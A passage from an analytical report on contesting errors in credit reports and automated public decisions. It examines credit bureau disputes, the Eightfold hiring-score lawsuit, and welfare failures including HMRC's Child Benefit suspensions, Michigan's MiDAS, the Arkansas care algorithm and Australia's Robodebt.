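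The FTC published a follow-up in 2015 on 121 participants who had at least one unresolved dispute. By then, 37 accepted that the original information was correct. The other 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong, and half of them planned to give up. The FTC did not report whether they were right, so some of those planning to give up may have had real errors on their reports. Corrections mostly lasted. Among people whose reports had changed, the FTC found only two cases, about 1%, in which deleted negative information reappeared.

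Both studies are now out of date. In 2017 and 2018 the bureaus removed court judgments and tax liens, which they had often attached to the wrong person, from credit reports. In 2024 Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and WorkMoney, an advocacy group, asked volunteers to check their own reports. More than 4,000 did. Nearly half found at least one mistake, and more than a quarter found one serious enough to hurt their credit. These numbers are not comparable with the FTC's, because people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer and nobody tested the reported mistakes by disputing them. They suggest that errors are still common, but they do not show how many would change a lending decision.

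### Asking the company that made the mistake

The act relies on the furnisher to investigate, but the furnisher is often the source of the error. When the bureau forwards Marta's dispute to the company that sold her car loan, an employee may look up the account, see that it still shows a balance and reply that the entry is correct. This confirms only that the two databases match, which they would even if the company had forgotten to close the account after selling the loan. A letter confirming the sale would settle the matter if someone read it.

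ProPublica reports that the credit score of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed the debt with the bureaus twice, then complained through the CFPB in June 2025. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt was hers, without addressing her documents. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, enclosing a letter in which the loan's account manager said she was not responsible for the debt. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it believed the dispute had not come from her.

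Sheppard sued all three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion settled shortly after ProPublica published her story in March. Equifax and Experian denied her allegations in court, and the case against them was still pending when ProPublica reported the settlement. Sheppard needed a lawsuit even though her complaint was about as easy to check as a complaint can be, since it required no opinion about whether she was a good borrower.

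One reason may be that the bureaus spend little time on each dispute. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million lines of credit reports. If they had handled every line themselves over 250 eight-hour days, they would have had about 32 seconds for each, which is too little to read a letter, compare it with an account history and phone somebody about the difference. Software handles much of the process, though, and TransUnion says it has since added staff.

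The bureaus also have weak incentives to do better. Lenders pay for credit reports, and the people described in them, such as Sheppard, can't take their files elsewhere. Keeping disputes quick and cheap for furnishers satisfies companies that both supply the bureaus' data and buy their reports.

The CFPB made a broader version of this complaint when it sued Experian on 7 January 2025 over what its announcement called "sham investigations". According to the agency's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, Experian routinely just forwarded disputes to the furnisher and applied the furnisher's answer, even when it had evidence that the furnisher was unreliable. According to Goodwin, the CFPB also accused Experian of failing to notify furnishers of disputed information in more than 2 million cases and of missing the reinvestigation deadline more than 100,000 times.

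The CFPB also alleges that Experian let deleted accounts back into people's files when a new furnisher reported them, because it did not properly match the new entries to the ones it had removed. A debt can get a new furnisher whenever it is sold, which is how Marta's duplicate arose. She could win her dispute and find the duplicate back in her file after the next sale.

Experian says that the suit is "completely without merit" and that it investigates every dispute thoroughly. In March 2025 a judge refused to pause the case so that the CFPB's new acting director could review it, according to Law360. The court dismissed some claims as too late but let the CFPB amend its complaint, and in October 2025 it rejected Experian's last motion to dismiss. Experian filed its answer in November, and in January 2026 the judge struck out some of its defences. As of July 2026, the two sides were still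 exchanging evidence. The rulings so far have mainly been about deadlines and whether the CFPB alleged enough for the case to proceed, so no court has decided whether the investigations were shams.

### What happened when enforcement weakened

The CFPB also receives complaints from the public and forwards them to the companies. A company has up to 60 days to give a final response and must say whether it provided relief, which for a credit bureau usually means changing the report. The bureaus don't publish how often people win disputes made directly to them, so these complaints are one of the few public measures of how the bureaus respond.

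Relief became much more common after the CFPB criticised the bureaus' investigations in 2022. ProPublica found that under the Biden administration the rate rose to about ten times its 2020 level. In February 2025, however, the Trump administration put Russell Vought in charge of the CFPB, and he ordered it to stop nearly all its work. The agency dropped several cases, including a lawsuit against TransUnion over alleged deceptive practices. In July 2024 it had also approved an action over TransUnion's handling of disputes, but it never brought the action.

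The results at the three bureaus then diverged. Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax showed no similar fall. Just before the change of government, it had agreed to a consent order, a legally binding settlement, under which it paid $15 million and promised to reform how it handled disputes. Among other things, the order bars Equifax from relying on faulty information from creditors or automatically dismissing a repeated complaint.

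The bureaus reply that many complaints are illegitimate. Some come from credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries and may challenge accurate ones, hoping the bureau will delete them. Experian told ProPublica that it investigates "all legitimate" complaints, but did not answer specific questions about the decline. TransUnion said it had begun sending poorly documented complaints from third parties to an internal channel.

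Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints about all kinds of companies in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The agency blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers. Goodwin notes that some people use ChatGPT to draft their complaints, and that the bureaus have software that rejects batches of complaints with similar wording. This software could easily reject a complaint about a real error because a chatbot gave it the same wording as others.

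But bad complaints can't plausibly explain Experian's figures on their own. If the number of justified complaints had stayed the same and every additional complaint was bogus, a doubling of complaints would have lowered Experian's relief rate from 20% to 10%. Complaints would have had to increase about twentyfold to push the rate below 1%. Equifax is also a useful comparison because the CFPB's form lets people complain about several companies in one session, and many of the same people presumably complained about all three bureaus. A change in how Experian handled or classified complaints is a more likely explanation.

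It is harder to say how many real errors went uncorrected as a result, because companies choose their own labels for their responses and some people may have got a correction through an internal channel instead. The timing and the contrast with Equifax suggest that enforcement matters, but there are only three companies to compare. The consent order also did not guarantee a proper investigation, since Equifax was one of the bureaus that told Sheppard her ex-husband's debt was hers. However, Equifax had about a year to make many of the changes, and her complaint arrived during that year.

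The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (December 2025) supports parts of this account. It covers January 2024 to June 2025, when the agency received more than 5.6 million complaints, almost 4.8 million of them about credit and consumer reporting. Over time, Experian reported relief less often and used administrative responses, which do not address the substance of a complaint, more often. The CFPB also found that the bureaus sent many people identical or nearly identical replies, and it separately counted replies that a bureau had used more than 1,000 times. In the latest months, all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to respond.

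The report also found that the bureaus and the people complaining about them often disagree about whether a dispute has already taken place. About 90% of complainants said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Experian confirmed an earlier attempt in at least that share of cases, but Equifax did so in only about 37% and TransUnion in about 30%. Some of these people may have been mistaken or untruthful, and some may have disputed through a third party that the bureau didn't recognise, but disagreement over whether a review took place is a sign of a poor review process in any case.

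The CFPB has since made complaining harder. In February 2026 it added three notices warning that companies might ignore complaints from people who had not first disputed the error directly, and in June it announced further changes to the complaint portal. In August it said it would stop publishing people's accounts of their complaints, along with its data visualisations, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Some of these changes may help staff find genuine complaints among the bogus ones, but they will also make it harder for outsiders to notice a pattern in how companies treat complaints.

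The legal right to correct a credit report has not changed since 2024, and people can still sue, as Sheppard did. But suing a company over one line in a file is a lot to ask of someone trying to buy a house. The competence argument's assumption about data is plausible if reviewers examine the evidence, but it gives them no reason to do so.

### Hiring scores and the Eightfold suit

In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) argue that the act covers AI systems that score job applicants. They are suing Eightfold AI, a California company that sells hiring software to large employers, including Microsoft and PayPal. They allege that the software gathers information about applicants from sources such as social media and their internet activity, then predicts their "likelihood of success" in a job on a scale from 0 to 5. They also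 allege that employers often discard low-ranked applications before anyone reads them, and that applicants cannot see or correct the information.

The plaintiffs claim that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, so they do not have to show that its scores are biased or inaccurate. The act's definition includes businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A consumer report can cover someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics as well as their debts, and the act names employment as one use for such reports. The complaint quotes a speaker in the 1970 congressional debate who feared that computers would reduce people to "impersonal 'blips' and keypunch holes in a stolid and unthinking machine".

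Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally shared or its customers provided. It has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it is not a consumer reporting agency and that its Match Score is not a consumer report. The CFPB issued guidance in 2024 that the act covers algorithmic scores for employment, but withdrew it in 2025. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by around September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

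If the plaintiffs win, job applicants would be better off than Marta in one way. An employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report must first send a warning with a copy of the report. It must then wait a reasonable time before making the decision and sending a final notice, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains. If the software had attributed someone else's dismissal to an applicant, she could therefore point out the error while the employer could still change its mind. However, the act doesn't require the employer to keep the job open until the dispute is over.

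The score would be harder to challenge. Someone whose work history was correct, but whom the software rated 2 out of 5, would be in the same position as an applicant with an accurate credit report and a poor score. She might not be able to get the rating from Eightfold, because the company could argue that the rating is one of the "predictors" the act lets agencies leave out when they disclose a file. The copy of the report that the employer has to send her might include the rating, but knowing it would not give her a way to dispute it.

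## What did people gain by challenging wrong data and misapplied rules in welfare systems?

Welfare is a harder test of correction rights than credit reporting, because even a successful correction can come too late to pay the rent. Someone who loses a loan or a job because of a false record can apply elsewhere, but a family whose benefit stops has nowhere else to claim it and may need the money that week. In Britain, Michigan and Arkansas, public agencies made many wrong decisions because of mistakes that someone with the right documents could have found.

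### Britain's missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying for years after the family has moved abroad. In 2024 it piloted a scheme that matched claims against Home Office travel records to find absences of 12 weeks or more, and it expanded the scheme in August 2025. By October, HMRC had opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. In each case HMRC stopped the payments immediately and wrote to ask for proof of residence.

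HMRC says that its staff decided whom to suspend and that it did not use automated decision-making. A right that applies only to fully automated decisions, like the one in Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, might therefore not have helped these families, even though a data match had singled them out.

The travel data were incomplete. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so a cancelled trip could look like emigration. The scheme used only flight records, so people seemed never to have returned if they flew out and came back by ferry or train, or if they flew to Dublin and drove home to Northern Ireland. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* describes Sharna Vincent, whose family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter arrived two years later. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown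 as families impacted across the UK* reports that HMRC told Simon Pilbrow it had no record of his return from a five-day trip to Vienna, though he had flown both ways through Heathrow.

The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish residence. In the pilot, experienced staff first searched HMRC's payroll records for signs that the person was still working in the UK, which removed about one match in eight. For the expansion, HMRC had only temporary staff. It thought the check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The matching also covered five years of travel instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the expansion had begun. A family could therefore come under suspicion for an absence that ended before the child was born.

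The families knew they lived in the UK, but they could not see the travel records. HMRC could see both the travel and payroll records, but no longer compared them before stopping the money. It gave people a month to send return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. Someone who had never taken the trip would have had no return journey to document. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

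At first, people could only challenge the suspensions one at a time. HMRC had restored 589 payments by 28 October, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. By then, calls, press reports and complaints from MPs had shown that the problem was widespread. HMRC stopped opening enquiries, ran a simpler payroll check on every open case and let people confirm their eligibility by phone. By mid-November, HMRC had restored 5,327 payments through the payroll check alone, without those families having to send documents.

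In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave revised figures for the whole exercise:

| Position at end of month | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
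| July 2026 (27 July) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

About 61% of the closed cases were wrongful suspensions. In Northern Ireland the figure was 90%, or 744 of 826. Earlier official figures were first too low and then too high. HMRC initially told the Treasury Committee that, as of the end of October, about 15% of the people affected were eligible. By January it was reporting that it had reinstated more than 70%, a figure it later corrected.

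Even the final count is uncertain. HMRC probably let some ineligible claimants through by accepting people's word by phone. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of the 9,300 counted as ineligible may be eligible families. The number of ineligible cases has fallen by about 300 since the spring as people have asked HMRC to reconsider.

HMRC apologised and backdated the payments. It had closed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so most families waited weeks rather than years, though HMRC could not tell the auditors the average wait. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each.

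An internal audit in December 2025 found that no single senior official had been responsible for the scheme, and that staff had dropped the early payroll check without a formal risk assessment. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had suspended more eligible claimants than necessary but should keep using data in this way. The scheme found thousands of people who were no longer entitled to the money, and HMRC puts the savings at £60 million.

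HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It restored the payroll check to the start of the process, added ferry and rail records, and now gives people at least a month to reply before payments stop. In almost half of the first 650 cases it closed, the claimant was ineligible. Marks accepted all of the auditors' recommendations and said the scheme was now part of HMRC's normal business. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has opened its own inquiry.

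### MiDAS and the presumption of fraud

HMRC suspended payments while it asked questions, but Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let a computer decide who had committed fraud. From October 2013, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared benefit claims with the wages employers had reported. If the two seemed to conflict, the system could find fraud, impose a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits and start collecting the money. The state later admitted that nobody had checked its findings, according to Bridge Michigan.

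The matching was often wrong because employers report wages by the quarter, while people claim benefits by the week. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Her employer correctly reports $7,800. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $600 a week, so she seems to have hidden $600 of income in every week she claimed. Australia's Robodebt scheme later made a similar mistake with annual income.

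Even a real overpayment is not fraud unless the person meant to deceive the agency. MiDAS sent people a questionnaire about their intentions, often to an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and gave them ten days to answer. It treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud, even though a person who didn't reply was at least as likely to have never seen the questionnaire as to have meant to deceive the agency.

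The agency could have cleared the woman in the example by phoning her employer. She could also have cleared herself with her payslips, but only if she knew about the accusation. The state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals.

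Few people appealed. A 2017 review by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency counted 4,955 fraud cases that appeals had resolved and 62,784 in which the person had never appealed, so only about 7% of these cases went through an appeal. When the agency reviewed the 40,195 unappealed findings that the computer had made alone, it reversed 85% of them, or about 34,000, which suggests that people who didn't appeal had nearly as good a case as those who did.

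Accounts of MiDAS also often cite a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier, partial review. In that review, the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 85% figure is a better estimate for the fully automated decisions. The agency also reversed findings against people who had been overpaid through an honest mistake, so neither figure shows how many people had received the right amount.

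The other 22,589 unappealed cases had started with the computer and then gone to an investigator. WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases* reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 of all 62,784 cases, which implies that it reversed roughly 44% of those an investigator had handled. Human involvement helped, but investigators who start from a bad wage calculation will often repeat it. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) traced 72% of the reversals in these cases to averaged quarterly wages.

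The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, and a 2017 settlement in a federal lawsuit made that change binding. After the review, it refunded $20.8 million, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The refunds could not undo some of the harm the penalties had caused. Bridge Michigan describes one woman who had declared bankruptcy, and an electrician whose wife cried before Christmas after the state demanded $13,000.

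Compensation took much longer. In September 2015 Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency on behalf of everyone in their position, arguing that it had seized tax refunds and wages without due process. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month limit for giving notice of a claim ran from the day the agency took someone's money, not the day it accused them. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the court voted 4–3 to let the claim for damages go ahead. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), it had never before held that people could recover damages from the state in this way.

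The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. According to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the class had about 3,000 members, so the average payment was less than $7,000 before legal fees. MiDAS had accused about 40,000 people. Those who first lost money before 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit, got nothing from the settlement, even if the mistake in their case was clear.

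### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled and older people live at home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used professional discretion to decide how many hours of care they needed, up to a limit. The state then introduced an algorithm. Nurses still asked the questions, but the algorithm used the answers to sort people into one of 23 groups, and the group determined their hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

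Some people lost hours because of rule errors. The software company installed a version of the algorithm that did not properly account for diabetes. A separate coding mistake affected people with cerebral palsy and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

These errors were much harder to see than a missing flight or a misplaced week of wages. Someone with cerebral palsy could read her assessment, find her diagnosis correctly recorded and see nothing to dispute. The nurse could not see the error either, because it arose after the nurse entered the answers. A hearing officer who compared the assessment with her medical records would have found that they matched.

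The errors came to light because Legal Aid of Arkansas, a nonprofit law firm, sued the state and was able to examine how the algorithm worked. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that barred the department from using the algorithm on the people who had sued, but it did so because the department had probably given the public inadequate notice, not because of the errors. Arkansas law required the department to announce proposed rules and let the public comment on them. The department had announced that it was merging two home-care programmes, but not that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion.

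In May 2018 the trial judge struck down the rule entirely. The department issued an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm, but the judge blocked that too. A different assessment system replaced the algorithm in January 2019, three years after the first cuts. Correcting a calculation could give someone more hours from then on, but it couldn't make up for the help with meals and washing they had already missed.

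### Who has to prove the mistake

In all three cases, the burden of proof fell in practice on the person with less access to the evidence. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, an internal HMRC report argued that stopping the money first would get people to call and show that they were entitled to it. It presumably did, but it also put pressure on people whom HMRC could have cleared from its own payroll records, and it punished anyone who missed the letter. In Michigan, people had to disprove an accusation based on a calculation they had not seen, and in Arkansas they would have had to find a software bug.

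American credit-reporting law protects people better on this point, at least on paper, because a bureau must delete an entry that nobody can verify. A similar rule for benefits would require the agency to confirm a suspicious match before acting on it. This would not be practical for every fact, since HMRC has no payroll record for a parent who does not work, and only the family may be able to show where it lives. The agency could reasonably ask that parent for evidence, but it has much less reason to ask someone whose UK employer sends it tax every month.

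### Who waits while the agency checks

While a challenge is pending, either the recipient goes without payments or the government keeps making them. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must give people a hearing before it ends the welfare payments they live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. The court weighed the harm to the individual, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. It thought disability decisions were less prone to error because they rested largely on medical reports, and that recipients were less likely to be destitute because those benefits did not depend on financial need.

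By the same test, HMRC could fairly clearly have afforded to check Child Benefit claims before suspending payments, as it now does. A family with two children receives about £45 a week at 2026–27 rates. If every family in the scheme had two children, each week of suspension withheld about £420,000 from the 9,300 claimants who turned out to be ineligible and about £650,000 from the 14,400 who were eligible. Paying the ineligible group for another month would have cost about £1.8 million, some of it recoverable, compared with the £60 million HMRC says the exercise saved.

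HMRC had reason to expect better results, because 61% of its enquiries in the pilot had found an ineligible claimant. But the pilot process began with the payroll check, and even then about four in ten suspensions affected eligible families.

Arkansas was a partial exception, because Medicaid rules generally let people keep their existing care if they ask for a hearing before a cut takes effect. However, the state may try to recover the cost of that care if they lose. Someone with little money and no way to tell whether the algorithm has made a mistake might sensibly decide not to take that risk.

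### One correction at a time

A successful challenge usually fixed one person's case but not the cause of the error. MiDAS kept averaging other people's wages after a Michigan judge threw out a fraud finding. A mother in Belfast persuaded HMRC that she had come home through Dublin, but the next family to take the same route still appeared to have emigrated. Reviewers see one file at a time, so a mistake that affects thousands of people can look like an isolated error in each file.

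Agencies can look for patterns, but they have to count the right things. HMRC monitored complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, and these did not rise, while calls from people in the travel-data scheme went from 4% of open enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. Most of the suspensions came after those calls began to increase, but HMRC did not recognise the problem until mid-October. If it had recorded why each restored payment had stopped, the missing return journeys would have shown up quickly. A correction right could require agencies to record these reasons, and to pause and check similar cases once the same fault has turned up several times.

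Michigan had even clearer evidence that its fraud findings were unreliable. It lost nine out of ten appeals, which should have led it to question the findings that people hadn't appealed. The agency's eventual review helped far more people than the appeals had, because people didn't have to request it.

### When a narrow right would have been enough

A right to contest decisions only on checkable grounds would have been enough for most of the British families if it had worked before their payments stopped. They needed someone to look at a payslip or accept that they had returned from holiday, not a better interpretation of residence. Residence can require judgment when a family divides its time between two countries, but few of the people in the news reports did so.

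Correcting the wages would also have removed the supposed overpayment, and the accusation with it, for people in Michigan who had only worked for part of a quarter. Someone who had received too much by mistake would have needed more than a correction, because she was disputing what she had intended. A narrow right would let her object that the agency had not given her proper notice and get a new decision, but she could not challenge that decision if an official then read her explanation and disbelieved her.

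In Arkansas, a narrow right to contest decisions would have been enough for the people whose conditions the software had miscounted, if someone with access to the code had been looking for the error. It would have helped people less if their hours fell because the algorithm worked as its designers intended. *Ledgerwood* helped those people too, but only because the state had adopted the rule improperly, and no court decided whether 32 hours of care a week was enough for Tammy Dobbs.

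## What does a challenge to the system's legal authority achieve?

Courts that review officials usually separate whether an official had the power to make a decision from whether the decision was a good one. A traffic warden has no power to ticket a car outside the area they patrol, however badly the driver parked. In *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin* (1990), Justice Gerard Brennan of Australia's High Court explained that judges enforce the limits of an official's power, while the merits of a decision, as far as they can be separated from its legality, are for the official to judge.

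A challenge to an automated system's authority relies on the same distinction. The defect can take several forms:

- No law lets a machine make the decision. A statute may give a power to "an officer", and a computer is not an officer.
- The system decides something outside its assigned scope. If Marta's lender lets its system handle only loans of up to €10,000, the system has no authority to refuse her €12,000.
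- The law requires someone to exercise a discretion, and nobody does.
- The method has no legal basis. An agency may have every right to recover overpayments and to use a computer, but not to calculate the overpayments in a way the statute doesn't allow.

An unlawful method is easy to confuse with a rule error, but comparing the code with the policy would not reveal it, because the system's owner intended the rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an unlawful method for more than four years.

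### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Centrelink, the agency that pays them, had long compared the income people reported with tax records to find possible overpayments. If someone didn't respond to its questions, it asked their employer or bank for the fortnightly figures. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), Centrelink dropped that step under Robodebt and instead spread the person's annual income from tax records evenly over the fortnights they had been employed. This let it go from about 20,000 potential debts a year to 20,000 a week.

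Suppose a student can receive A$500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400. (The real formulas are more complicated.) She works full time for the first half of the tax year, earning A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claiming nothing. Then she starts her course, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and receives the full A$500 each time, exactly as the law allows. Her employer keeps her on its books all year, so the tax record shows A$26,000 over 26 fortnights:

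26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$200. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$3,900 in total, although she owes nothing. Centrelink often added a 10% penalty for failing to respond, which would bring the bill to A$4,290.

The calculation resembles Michigan's but uses a year instead of a quarter. The tax office's figure and the student's own reports are both correct. The only error is the assumption connecting them, which the department had reason to know was false. Carney (2026) notes in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that the department's own data showed fewer than one in ten of its clients had steady fortnightly incomes.

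The method was unlawful because the Social Security Act based benefits on actual income in each fortnight, which an annual average cannot show. The scheme also made people disprove their debts, when Centrelink should have had to prove them. The student could have used old payslips to disprove her debt, but Robodebt went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, and many people no longer had their payslips.

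The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation.

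### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

People who took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. The tribunal carried out merits review, which is more than the proposal would allow. In March 2017 Terry Carney, then a part-time member, ruled that averaging was unlawful, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that a later inquiry counted 431 cases in which the tribunal declined to accept a debt because it rested on averaging. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions that might forbid it.

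The tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the arguments public, but the department never appealed. It accepted the individual rulings against it and kept averaging other people's income. According to the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), it also failed to tell all the tribunal's members about those rulings.

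The tribunal's broad powers therefore helped people one at a time, and few people reached it. Victoria Legal Aid found that only 1.1% of debts went through even a formal internal review, and many of the officials who carried out those reviews used averaging again.

### Amato's six fortnights

A court ruling on what the law allows is public and applies to everyone in the same position, so Victoria Legal Aid looked for a client who could take the question to the Federal Court. Its first client was Madeleine Masterton, whom Centrelink was pursuing for A$3,725. Within a week of her filing the case, Centrelink cut the debt to A$603. It then recalculated the debt without averaging, found that she owed nothing, and argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

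Masterton got the best correction she could have hoped for, and the government used it to try to stop her from challenging its authority. This makes it hard to treat the checkable grounds as a single package. If an agency can end every lawsuit by correcting the individual decision, it can keep using an unlawful method indefinitely.

Victoria Legal Aid filed a second case in June 2019 for Deanna Amato, who had received a study benefit for six fortnights in 2012. She had worked full time earlier in the same tax year, so averaging put her income during those fortnights at almost four times the true figure. Centrelink posted eight letters to an address she had left, then took her tax refund of about A$1,710. After she sued, it asked her employer for payslips and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. Further calculations, which her lawyers obtained under freedom of information law, showed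 that it had actually underpaid her by more than A$480.

Amato's case concerned six fortnights, but it produced results that 431 tribunal rulings could not. Two weeks before the hearing, the government told its staff to stop relying on averaging alone, and it then conceded the case. On 27 November 2019 the court declared, with both sides' consent, that the demand for payment was invalid. Amato got her refund back and, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), A$92 in interest.

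The court did not need to decide what Amato had earned or how well averaging worked in general, but the reasons attached to its orders assessed the official's inference as well as the official's power. The official could conclude that she owed money only by assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight. Nothing in the file supported that assumption, and her own reports contradicted it, so the conclusion was irrational. In Australian law, an official who draws a conclusion that no evidence could support has gone beyond their power. This is a very undemanding standard for an inference, and the approach resembles Leventhal's. Amato's case would have been harder to argue under a version of the proposal that barred reviewers from assessing inferences at all.

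### The Royal Commission and the settlements

The government began refunding the debts in 2020. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement of about A$112 million for people who had paid. The claimants had alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, but they did not have the documents to show it.

Those documents emerged after August 2022, when a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. Besides the 2014 advice, they included an outside law firm's draft advice from August 2018, which concluded that averaging was not permitted. The department never asked the firm to finalise the draft, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

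Holmes reported in July 2023 and criticised the tribunal, the ombudsman and other watchdogs for doing so little to hinder the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the recommendations, which include publishing first-instance tribunal rulings that involve significant points of law, creating a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and giving independent experts access to the business rules and algorithms.

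The new evidence also reopened the class action. Two members of the class tried to appeal against the 2021 settlement so that they could sue for misfeasance in public office, which requires showing that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The government settled before the hearing, and Beach approved the deal in June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million. Up to A$475 million of the new money is for compensation, and the rest is for legal and administrative costs.

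If Centrelink took money from someone on the basis of averaging alone, that person can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. Others can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 available for psychiatric illness. The court expects the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, almost nine years after *Amato*.

The terms also show how an authority defect differs from a wrong answer. Some people in the class had been overpaid, and a lawful recalculation produced a debt at least as large as the sum Centrelink had collected. They can still get A$1,000 if they show that the unlawful demand harmed them. But people who answered Centrelink's first letter by sending in their income details get nothing, because Centrelink based their debts on those details. They may have found the letter just as frightening, and some probably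 spent days looking for payslips.

### When "must" became "may"

In a smaller Australian scandal, nobody used a discretion that the law gave to officials. Unemployed people on benefits have to meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, those who repeatedly fail to do so without a reasonable excuse can lose their payments. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment in such cases. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that an official who rejected someone's excuse still had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. A penalty might not be appropriate if, for instance, the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

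After the amendment, the software still cancelled the payment automatically once an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that this was unlawful, and that the officials had not considered the extra question either. The employment department had drafted the amendment and then assured Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, that no process needed to change. The department's policy team assumed its lawyers knew about the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment.

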